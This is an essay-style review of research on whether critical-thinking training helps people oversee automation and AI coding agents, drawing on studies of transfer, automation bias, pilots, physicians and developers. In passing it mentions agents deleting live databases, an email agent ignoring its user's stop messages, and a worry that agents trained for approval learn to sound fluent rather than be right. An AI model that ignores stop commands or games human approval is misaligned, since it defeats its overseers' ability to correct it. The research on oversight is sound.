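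Clearing House Unterricht describes one successful example, a study by Zvia Kaberman and Yehudit Dori with more than 900 chemistry pupils. Some of the pupils learned a scheme for classifying questions and practised writing complex ones. In the final test, which covered claims about a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice, they did far better than the others. The topics were new to the pupils, but the test told them to examine the information critically, an instruction that someone reading an agent's log doesn't get.

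Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, combined 71 research reports from 48 years and found that students' critical thinking improved substantially during college. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), the gain over four years was nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 72nd percentile.

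It is hard to know how much of this gain comes from college because, as Slate Star Codex complains, most studies in this field test students when they arrive and when they leave, without a comparison group. People might improve just as much between 18 and 22 without college. The gains have also shrunk over the decades. In more recent test data from an OECD report, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Higher education and critical thinking* (2022), 58% of entering students and 47% of leaving students scored in the two lowest bands.

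Huber and Kuncel's most useful finding for an employer considering a critical thinking course is that extra teaching of the skill did not produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing programmes emphasise critical thinking, but nursing students improved no more than other students.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Abrami and colleagues mostly compared groups at the end of a course, while Huber and Kuncel examined what remained after years of study. A course could give students an advantage that later fades, or that their classmates make up by writing essays and doing experiments. Huber and Kuncel's less encouraging result is more relevant to a supervisor who took a course months ago, because that supervisor depends on what has lasted.

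### Near and far transfer

None of these scores shows what people do outside a test. Near transfer means using a skill in a setting similar to the one where a person learned it, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of a familiar engine. Far transfer means using it in a very different setting, as when a chess player applies a principle of the game to running a business.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about far transfer. In the 1990s, Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs, while Halpern wrote that numerous studies had shown people could learn critical thinking in ways that carry over. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame much of the disagreement on comparing different kinds of transfer. One experimenter calls transfer "far" because the subject changed, while another calls it "far" because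 a year passed.

They propose nine dimensions instead of one, six of which describe how far apart the two settings are. The table applies them to a developer who took a philosophy course in critical thinking and now supervises a coding agent.

| Dimension | Philosophy course | Supervising the agent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Arguments about ethics or politics | Code, commands and databases | Far |
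| Place | Seminar room | Office or home | Fairly far |
| Time | One term | Months or years later | Far |
| Purpose | Understanding an argument and earning a grade | Getting a job finished | Far |
| Social setting | Class discussion and essays written alone | Usually alone with the agent | Fairly near |
| Format | Essays and printed arguments | Logs, code and approval prompts | Medium |

The other three dimensions concern the skill itself. The first is how general it is. A philosophy course teaches broad principles, such as looking for evidence against a claim, whereas a course on databases might teach an exact procedure. The second is whether speed, accuracy or the choice of approach has to improve. A developer facing an approval prompt may need all three, though philosophy courses rarely train speed. The third is how much people have to remember. Sometimes they only need to carry out a method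 that someone has pointed out to them. The developer has to recall the method and recognise that it applies, and many people fail to do this.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so they are strong only where they meet.

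Before the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so the general divides the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. When the researchers told students that the story might help, 76% found all or part of the ray solution, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. Among students who read a less similar story, in which the general divides the army to stage a parade, 49% did.

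The researchers then left students to notice the similarity for themselves. 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried the medical puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told, only three did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

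Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about three quarters of its details, so the students without a hint had the information they needed but didn't see that it was relevant.

Students did better in another experiment, where they had only one story to remember. Without a hint, 43% found the solution, and the total rose to 76% after they received one. This was still an easy test of memory, because only minutes passed between the story and the puzzle. Other psychologists later found no transfer when they separated the two by six minutes and a change of context. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison and found that students without a hint did no better than those who had never read the story. According to *Transfer*, a review for biology education, teachers also find that students who have learned a concept often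 don't realise it applies in a new context.

People can also carry over the wrong lesson. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem, many suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Of these students, 42% then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. That would not work, because the healthy tissue would receive the same total dose as the tumour. A developer who learned to trust passing tests on an earlier project could make a similar mistake with an agent that writes both the code and the tests.

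These experiments suggest that a supervisor may know how to expose a fault but not think to do it. The students' hint was very vague, so an alert might be useful without identifying the fault. But the students got the hint only once, with a problem it applied to, unlike the frequent false alarms that people learn to ignore.

### Statistics students on the telephone

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people a rule instead of relying on a single story, which is a weak way to teach. The rule was the law of large numbers, which says that a large random sample tends to resemble the whole population more closely than a small one does. After as little as 25 minutes of training, people used the rule more often and more correctly on everyday problems. Those who had seen examples from one broad area, such as judgements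 about people, improved just as much in other areas.

Those volunteers took the test straight after the lesson, so the rule was fresh in their minds. To remove that advantage, the researchers phoned 193 men taking a statistics course at the University of Michigan and asked for their opinions on sport. They randomly assigned each man to be called in either the first or the last week of term. None of the students suspected that the call was connected with the course.

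One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. Many people suggest that the player stops trying. A statistical answer is that the winner has probably had an unusually good year, so his next is likely to be closer to his normal standard. In the first week of the course, 16% of the students gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% in the last week. On a question about early-season batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. On two other questions the course made no difference, and the researchers could not explain why.

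This is better evidence of far transfer than the classroom tests provide, because the subject, place and apparent purpose all changed and nobody gave the students a hint. However, the students tested in the last week were still taking the course, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted into the following year. It also had no comparison group of students taking other subjects, who might have improved a little over the term too. Even after a term of statistics, most students did not reason statistically about the Rookie of the Year.

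Fong and colleagues also found that a cue can prompt people to think statistically. They asked people why a traveller's second meal at an excellent restaurant is usually disappointing. Among students with no statistical training, 5% gave a statistical answer, but half did when told that the traveller couldn't read the menu and had chosen by dropping a pencil on it. A cue doesn't replace knowledge, though. Only about 10% of the untrained students' statistical answers were good ones, compared with nearly 80% of those from scientists with a lot of training. In another experiment, reminding people of the law of large numbers without teaching it had no effect.

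The results may differ from those of the fortress experiments because of what people learned. The students of statistics practised a rule on many examples, and most people already have a rough idea of that rule from games and sport. Fong and colleagues warn that brief training may help only with problems that some untrained people already get right. A supervisor might therefore find it easier to apply a familiar idea more widely, such as not trusting a single successful test, than to learn a new one.

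The reasoning people practise in their field also seems to matter. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on everyday problems. Training in psychology and medicine had large effects on statistical reasoning and on spotting confounded causes, while training in chemistry had none. Chemists may get less practice at such reasoning because they can usually control their experiments more tightly than psychologists and doctors, who constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people.

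### A detective game and a racing decision

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether a short course could stop people from looking only for evidence that they are right. This is the closest experiment to a supervisor's problem. Business students in Paris played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game led them into biased decisions, then showed them their mistakes and gave them practice problems with feedback.

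One lesson was about testing causes. Suppose a cake turns out well after a cook replaces butter with margarine, sugar with honey and white flour with brown. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the cook should bake the cake again with sugar and keep the other two changes. Many people would keep the honey, so they wouldn't find out whether the cake would have been just as good without it.

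In a separate class, the students later decided whether a racing team should enter a race in cold weather or withdraw at a large cost. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive. Students could see that an engine failure was almost certain only if they compared it with a second graph, of races without failures. Nobody told them that the case was related to the game.

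In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the training game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. If the training caused the difference, it changed the decision of about one student in seven. The original abstract reported a 29% reduction, but these rates imply 19%, the figure in the journal's current abstract.

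The students chose their own training dates, so those who signed up early may have been more careful to begin with. They scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also separately analyzed the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. Among them the gap was larger, 48.0% against 72.7%. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but only random assignment could rule it out.

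It is less certain how long the benefit lasts. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. This was not significantly worse than the result for students who had played more recently, but the group was small, and its nine-point advantage over the untrained students could be due to chance.

The racing case differed greatly from the game in subject and appearance but was similar in other ways, since both were business school exercises done alone and without an emergency. The case resembles reviewing an agent's finished work more than watching a live deletion. The lesson also applies to a common mistake by programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which was to rerun examples that already worked. Still, most of the trained business students made the worse choice even though they had all the evidence in front of them.

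### Training the mind in general

In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues tested whether training can strengthen memory or attention for every purpose, as some companies claim for the exercises they sell. They combined earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but far transfer, meaning improvement in dissimilar skills such as reasoning or language, was small at best. The average far-transfer effect was zero after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

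Barnett and Ceci argued that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided, because an average can hide success under some conditions and failure under others. But for this kind of training, Sala and colleagues found no real variation between programmes or age groups after the same corrections, so there was no sign that the average of zero hid success in a minority of them.

The memory-training result is a good reason not to buy brain-training games for people who watch AI agents. It is weaker evidence against teaching critical thinking, because a course gives people rules and questions to use, while memory training tries to increase a general capacity. The telephone survey and the racing case both tested whether people applied a specific idea.

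### General skill or knowledge of the subject

These experiments bear on an older dispute among philosophers and psychologists. John McPeck argued in 1981 that all thinking is about something and that good reasons differ from field to field, so it makes no sense to teach critical thinking as a separate subject. On this view, a philosophy course prepares people to assess philosophical arguments, but they would need to learn about databases to assess database commands.

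McPeck's premise that all thinking is about something does not rule out critical thinking skills that carry over between subjects. All writing is about something too, yet someone who learns to write clearly about history can usually write clearly about gardening. The philosopher Robert Ennis accepts that people need knowledge of a subject to think critically about it, but holds that some principles apply in many subjects. For instance, a source with an interest in the outcome deserves extra checking in both medicine and politics. Harvey Siegel argues the same about the ability to recognise common reasoning errors, such as assuming that one event caused another because it came first.

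Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, makes a stronger case for subject knowledge. He argues that people notice the surface details of a problem, such as an army or a tumour, more readily than its underlying structure, which they learn to see mainly through long familiarity with the subject. A teacher can give students the maxim "consider other explanations", but a student who knows nothing about the subject won't be able to think of any. For example, a developer who wonders whether an agent is really connected to the test copy can't find out without knowing that two databases can have the same name and where to look up the address of each.

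Halpern agrees that transfer rarely happens by itself, and concludes that teachers should teach for it. She recommends that students practise one principle on problems that look very different, so that they learn to recognise its structure, and that they make a habit of checking their own thinking. Fong and colleagues' success with varied examples supports her. Willingham could answer that their rule was unusually easy to recognise in sport, and that the course still failed on two of the four questions.

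In a meta-analysis, Abrami and colleagues compared courses that taught general principles alone, courses that taught them within a subject, courses that immersed students in a subject without stating any principles, and mixtures. All four had positive effects, and the differences between them were not significant. The success of the courses that taught only general principles counts against McPeck's view that general teaching is empty, but their students may only have learned to do the tests, so the meta-analysis does not settle whether he is right.

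Teaching had a larger effect on critical thinking within the subject of the course (0.57) than on general tests (0.30), which seems to favour McPeck and Willingham. But many of the subject tests were home-made, and a teacher who writes both the course and the test may match them too closely. On standardised subject tests alone, the effect was 0.40.

Edward Glaser, who helped create the Watson-Glaser test, suggested in 1941 that the attitude of wanting evidence carries over most easily, while skill in finding and using it depends on knowledge of the subject. If he was right, a general critical thinking course might produce a developer who feels uneasy about a command but cannot tell what to check. Even the attitude may be hard to teach, since the average effect on attitudes in the meta-analysis was only 0.23, from 25 results.

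Both sides would agree that the database developer should learn about databases. They disagree about what a general course in critical thinking would add for someone who already knows the subject, and none of these experiments tested this with an AI system's output. Researchers could randomly assign experienced developers to a general course, a course on the relevant software or neither. Some months later, they could plant a defect that triggers no error message in an AI agent's work, without announcing a test. Giving half of each group a vague hint would show whether those who missed the defect lacked the knowledge or had not thought to use it.

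## Whether training helps people catch and override automation errors

An employer who sends supervisors on a critical thinking course assumes that critical thinkers question what a system does, that questioning reveals its errors, and that people stop the errors they find. Several research groups have tested parts of this argument, mostly with pilots, military officers and engineering students.

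### What the argument needs

People need a cue to start questioning what an automated system is doing. The developer moving a database can't question each of several hundred log lines, so something has to make the dangerous command stand out. Finding the error then takes time and knowledge of databases, and preventing the harm takes a stop button that works. Summer Yue understood what her email agent was doing wrong, but her messages didn't stop it.

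Weakness at any step in catching and stopping errors limits what a training course can achieve. Suppose a developer questions 60% of an agent's dangerous commands, recognizes the danger in 60% of those, and stops 90% of the commands they recognize as dangerous. They would stop about 32% of all dangerous commands. A course that made them question 80% would raise this to 43%. But if their attempts to stop the agent worked only a third of the time instead of 90%, the same course would raise the total from 12% to 16%.

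People who question the automation also often fail to find the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers nearly always looked beyond the required check but still missed many of the silent defects.

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, offer a rule for when to stop and think, based on interviews with US naval officers who had faced aircraft or ships of unknown intent. An officer should probably act immediately unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or puzzling.

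An approval prompt for an unexpected command to delete tables meets all three conditions, because nothing happens while the developer thinks. A deletion that is already running does not meet the first, so the developer should press stop before thinking it through. This is usually safe, because stopping an agent by mistake does far less harm than shooting down a friendly aircraft.

Critical thinking is therefore more useful for judging plans and reviewing finished work than in an emergency that lasts seconds, though it can still help there if people do it beforehand. Inexperienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as an unknown aircraft could in theory hit their ship. Experienced officers asked from what distance this enemy had fired in the past, which often gave them more time, and decided in advance what would make them shoot.

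### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Letting supervisors see a system fail during training can give them a reason to question it. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against gauges and graphs, but had to click on each one to see it, so the researchers could measure how much each person checked.

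In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 people. Some saw an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterward, though some complacency remained.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students on a different kind of failure, in which the diagnostic aid raises no alarm for a fault. They warned all the students to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the later test, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault for the first time. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had also seen the aid miss faults in training.

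The training taught students to distrust the aid's alarm but not its diagnoses. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. That is feasible for a life-support simulator with a few known faults, but a coding agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

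The students who had received only the warning caught up quickly. When the alarm failed a second time, 22% of them missed the fault, compared with 18% of the trained students. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had from the training. The training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be a disaster.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. All heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Half then saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in the meantime made no significant difference. The effect of one bad experience therefore seems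 to last through up to two hours of good performance, but the experiment can't show whether it lasts for weeks.

Students who had seen an early failure also checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. But five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognize that it was wrong, and four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An employer therefore can't tell whether a reviewer checked carefully just from a record that the reviewer opened the test results.

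These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conflict is mostly about the word "prevent". Seeing the aid fail greatly reduced the share of students who followed bad advice, from 20% to 5%, but it did not prevent the mistake entirely, and neither did the warning that all the students received.

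### Teaching officers to look for other explanations

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson taught officers a general method instead of demonstrating particular failures. An officer builds a story around an assessment, such as "this aircraft is about to attack", and works out what else should be true if the story is right. The officer then tests the story against the evidence, judges how many awkward assumptions it needs, and plans for the possibility that it is wrong.

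An incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, illustrates the method. An aircraft appeared at close range, flew towards a US ship and then began to circle. One officer suspected an attack, but to explain the circling he had to assume that the pilot's radar had broken. The captain thought it was a friendly pilot with a broken radio making a poor attempt at a recognition signal, which seemed more plausible than an attacker circling in plain view. He was right, but he had kept watching the aircraft and readied weapons in case he was wrong.

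The course also includes an exercise for people who feel sure of their conclusion. They imagine that a crystal ball that is never wrong has shown the conclusion to be false, although everything they have observed is true. They have to explain how that could be, then keep finding other explanations. A developer who is certain that an agent is working on the test copy might realise, after two or three attempts, that the settings file, which takes a few seconds to check, could point to the live database.

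Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. In the first trial, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, which had no comparison group, 35 officers had two training sessions of about two hours each. Before and after, the officers worked through simulated scenarios that stopped three times for questions about what an approaching aircraft or ship intended.

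Training made officers better at finding evidence against an assessment. In the first trial, trained officers listed an average of 1.4 conflicting facts at each stop, compared with 0.9 for the others. In the second, the average rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

Each trial used two scenarios, and training helped officers reach the right conclusion in only one of them. In that scenario, 77% of trained officers in the first trial agreed with an expert, compared with 43% of the others. In the second trial, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, but the increase was statistically significant at only one of the three stops. The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, and the people who ran the trials had developed the training.

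Officers also had a cue that supervisors usually lack, because the questions explicitly called for conflicting evidence and alternatives. The simulation stopped while officers answered. Everyone received the same instructions, so the comparison was fair. But while the trials show that training can improve questioning when someone asks for it, they don't show that trained officers would start questioning on their own during a busy watch.

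The method produced weaker results with army officers. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, gave 29 officers 90 minutes of training and compared them with eight who had none. The groups did not differ significantly in the number or overall quality of their arguments, although trained officers made fewer irrelevant remarks. Training seemed to stop officers from abandoning an assessment too readily on some problems and from keeping it too long on others.

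Confidence did not fall in any of the three trials, which is somewhat reassuring for employers who worry that critical thinking will make people indecisive. But none of the trials involved advice from a machine. The officers were judging aircraft and armies, and may have been less tempted to accept the first answer than someone reading an AI system's fluent recommendation.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

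Qazi and colleagues came closer to that situation in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

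Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in graded the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given sound recommendations and 73.3% for those given some flawed recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

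The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it, as the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), required from the start. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, but achieved nothing if they would have lost the same 14. The trial does show that 20 hours of such training did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

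Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object to calling the effect automation bias. The design leaves room for doubt because no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, for example, sound recommendations would have raised scores by about ten points, and the flawed set would have lowered scores by less than two.

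The trial also measured physicians' answers but not whether they had looked for evidence themselves. A physician who followed the adviser might have done so without checking, or might have studied the case, found it ambiguous and deferred to an adviser that was usually reliable. The Berlin researchers could partly tell these possibilities apart because they had recorded what each student opened.

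### Emergencies that pilots do not expect

Airline pilots practise for emergencies throughout their careers, but they often know what is coming. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies from their regular training, sometimes in the familiar way and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

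The pilots knew what to do, so their difficulty was recognising when to do it. The researchers concluded that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in deciding which one the situation requires. An announced drill on stopping a runaway agent would give a company's developers the same kind of practice.

In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues used a flight simulator to test whether varied, unpredictable training helps pilots. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a small propeller plane, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew in advance what would fail and practised the same failure several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied the wind and timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

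In the surprise test that followed, one engine lost most of its power during take-off, and the rudder later became much less effective. To land safely, the pilots had to work out that slowing down in the usual way could make the plane uncontrollable. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

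Varied practice is one of the clearest successes in research on training, and it required no extra flying time. However, the test came soon after the practice, and each group had only ten pilots. The pilots with varied practice were not significantly faster at naming the failures, but they seem to have better understood how engine power, speed and control were related.

Varied practice did not make pilots generally better at handling surprises. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. Pilots with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To prepare a developer for an unexpected deletion, an employer would probably need varied exercises on databases and permissions, because exercises in coping with surprise might not help.

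### Flying skills after years of automation

Training helps only if people keep what they learn. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two ever practised with the main automated flying aids off.

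The 16 pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. With the automated aids off, they strayed off course on only one of 48 course assignments during arrival. They did much worse at the mental work that a computer normally does, such as keeping track of the plane's position and working out what should come next. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

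The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter. All five who did not compare altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude, as did most of the 11 who did. In a later test, all the airspeed readings became unreliable, much as they had on Air France 447. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

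The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults, which would fit the results of the earlier experiment on unexpected emergencies.

These results fit the idea that automation weakens mental skills, but they do not measure a decline, because the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers flying without automation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) provide better evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to a set standard and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained their control skills well, but their mental skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

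Pilots can stay involved in flying while using automation by following what the computer does and checking its calculations. In the 2014 experiment, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors. Following the automation closely may help pilots keep their skills, but pilots with better skills may also find it easier to concentrate.

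### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured doctors' performance at four Polish centres before they began using AI, and again when they worked without it after using it regularly.

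Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists, according to The Decoder. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large.

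The timing makes AI a plausible cause, but something else could have changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. A particular reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures they did with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, which is lower than their unaided rate before AI arrived. Either the doctors' own ability to spot adenomas had declined so much that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer of them.

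Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have come to expect the screen to highlight adenomas and searched less carefully when it didn't. A reminder or a few unaided procedures might fix that, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study measured only what the doctors found, so its results fit either explanation.

### Learning to code with AI

Some supervisors may never learn the skills they would need. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill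 most relevant to checking an agent's code.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But it measured how much people learned from one short task, not what experienced engineers lose over the years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that people who used the assistant in a more engaged way learned more than those who delegated the work. However, they chose how to use it, so the people keenest to learn may also have been the ones who engaged more.

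Other experiments in the review had conflicting results. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it.

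Whether AI use harms learning therefore seems to depend on what people hand over to it. A junior developer who asks an agent why a command is safe may be learning to supervise it, while one who only accepts finished code may not be.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from such research that "oversight degrades the overseer", wearing down the abilities that supervision requires. They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers train agents to win approval, the agents may become better at sounding fluent than at being right.

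Much of the evidence for this comes from self-reports. Developers describe supervising agents as stultifying, or say they feel distant from code they must review. People can report their own boredom accurately, but they judge their own ability less reliably. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who judged test assertions were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

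Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. They call this initial evidence. The recordings show that people's brains worked differently while they had help, but they don't show that people became worse at catching errors.

The studies that did measure performance support narrower claims. The colonoscopy study found a decline in doctors' unaided work but did not test how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin found that people learned less, not that they lost existing skills. To show that oversight itself causes the damage, a study would have to follow people who supervise AI agents for months and test, before and after, how many of the agents' errors they catch. None of the studies described here did that.

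However, some evidence suggests that supervising a system that makes visible mistakes can be good training. The students in Berlin became better supervisors after seeing the aid fail, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after feedback on their first attempts. The greater danger may come from a system that rarely fails, or one whose failures its supervisor never notices.

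Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The two tools do differ in this way, but that does not show that people can't adapt. In the Berlin experiments, a single failure changed how people checked, although only for the function that had failed.

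Recommendations for employers include having supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI, and teaching them which errors to expect and how to notice that their attention is slipping. Practice without AI has the most support from research on pilots, whose mental skills faded within months when they stopped flying. US aviation rules already reflect this. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly alone by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments, which takes more mental work, is six months. An employer could set a similar limit for people who supervise agents, but its length would be a guess because nobody has measured how fast a developer's skills fade.

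## Trials of changing the supervisor's task

As well as relying on training, designers can adapt the task to the supervisor by marking doubtful advice, asking for fewer decisions or making the machine pause. Researchers have tested ways of presenting advice in randomised trials, but the evidence for fewer decisions and automatic pauses comes mostly from company records and single incidents.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

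Qazi, Ali and colleagues had shown in an earlier trial that physicians with AI training could still be misled by bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they tested a possible remedy. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to assess six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

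To set expectations, the researchers showed physicians in the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each recommendation, these physicians also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging across three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

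The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the confidence interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it.

The trial tested both cues together, but the traffic light probably produced most of the effect, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and so could not help a physician identify which recommendation to doubt. The result may also depend on who took part. The trial's registration, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, describes a single site in Lahore and requires participants to have at least ten hours of AI training.

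A coding tool could rate commands in the same way, and a developer could see a red light at a glance. But a green light next to a bad command could make things worse, particularly if the rating models miss the same errors as the agent.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to interrupt people as they make a decision so that they form their own view. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions on 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

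In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see the advice. In another they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third they waited 30 seconds while they were told that the AI was processing the image. Some of the other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence, and the rest had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing design |
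|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

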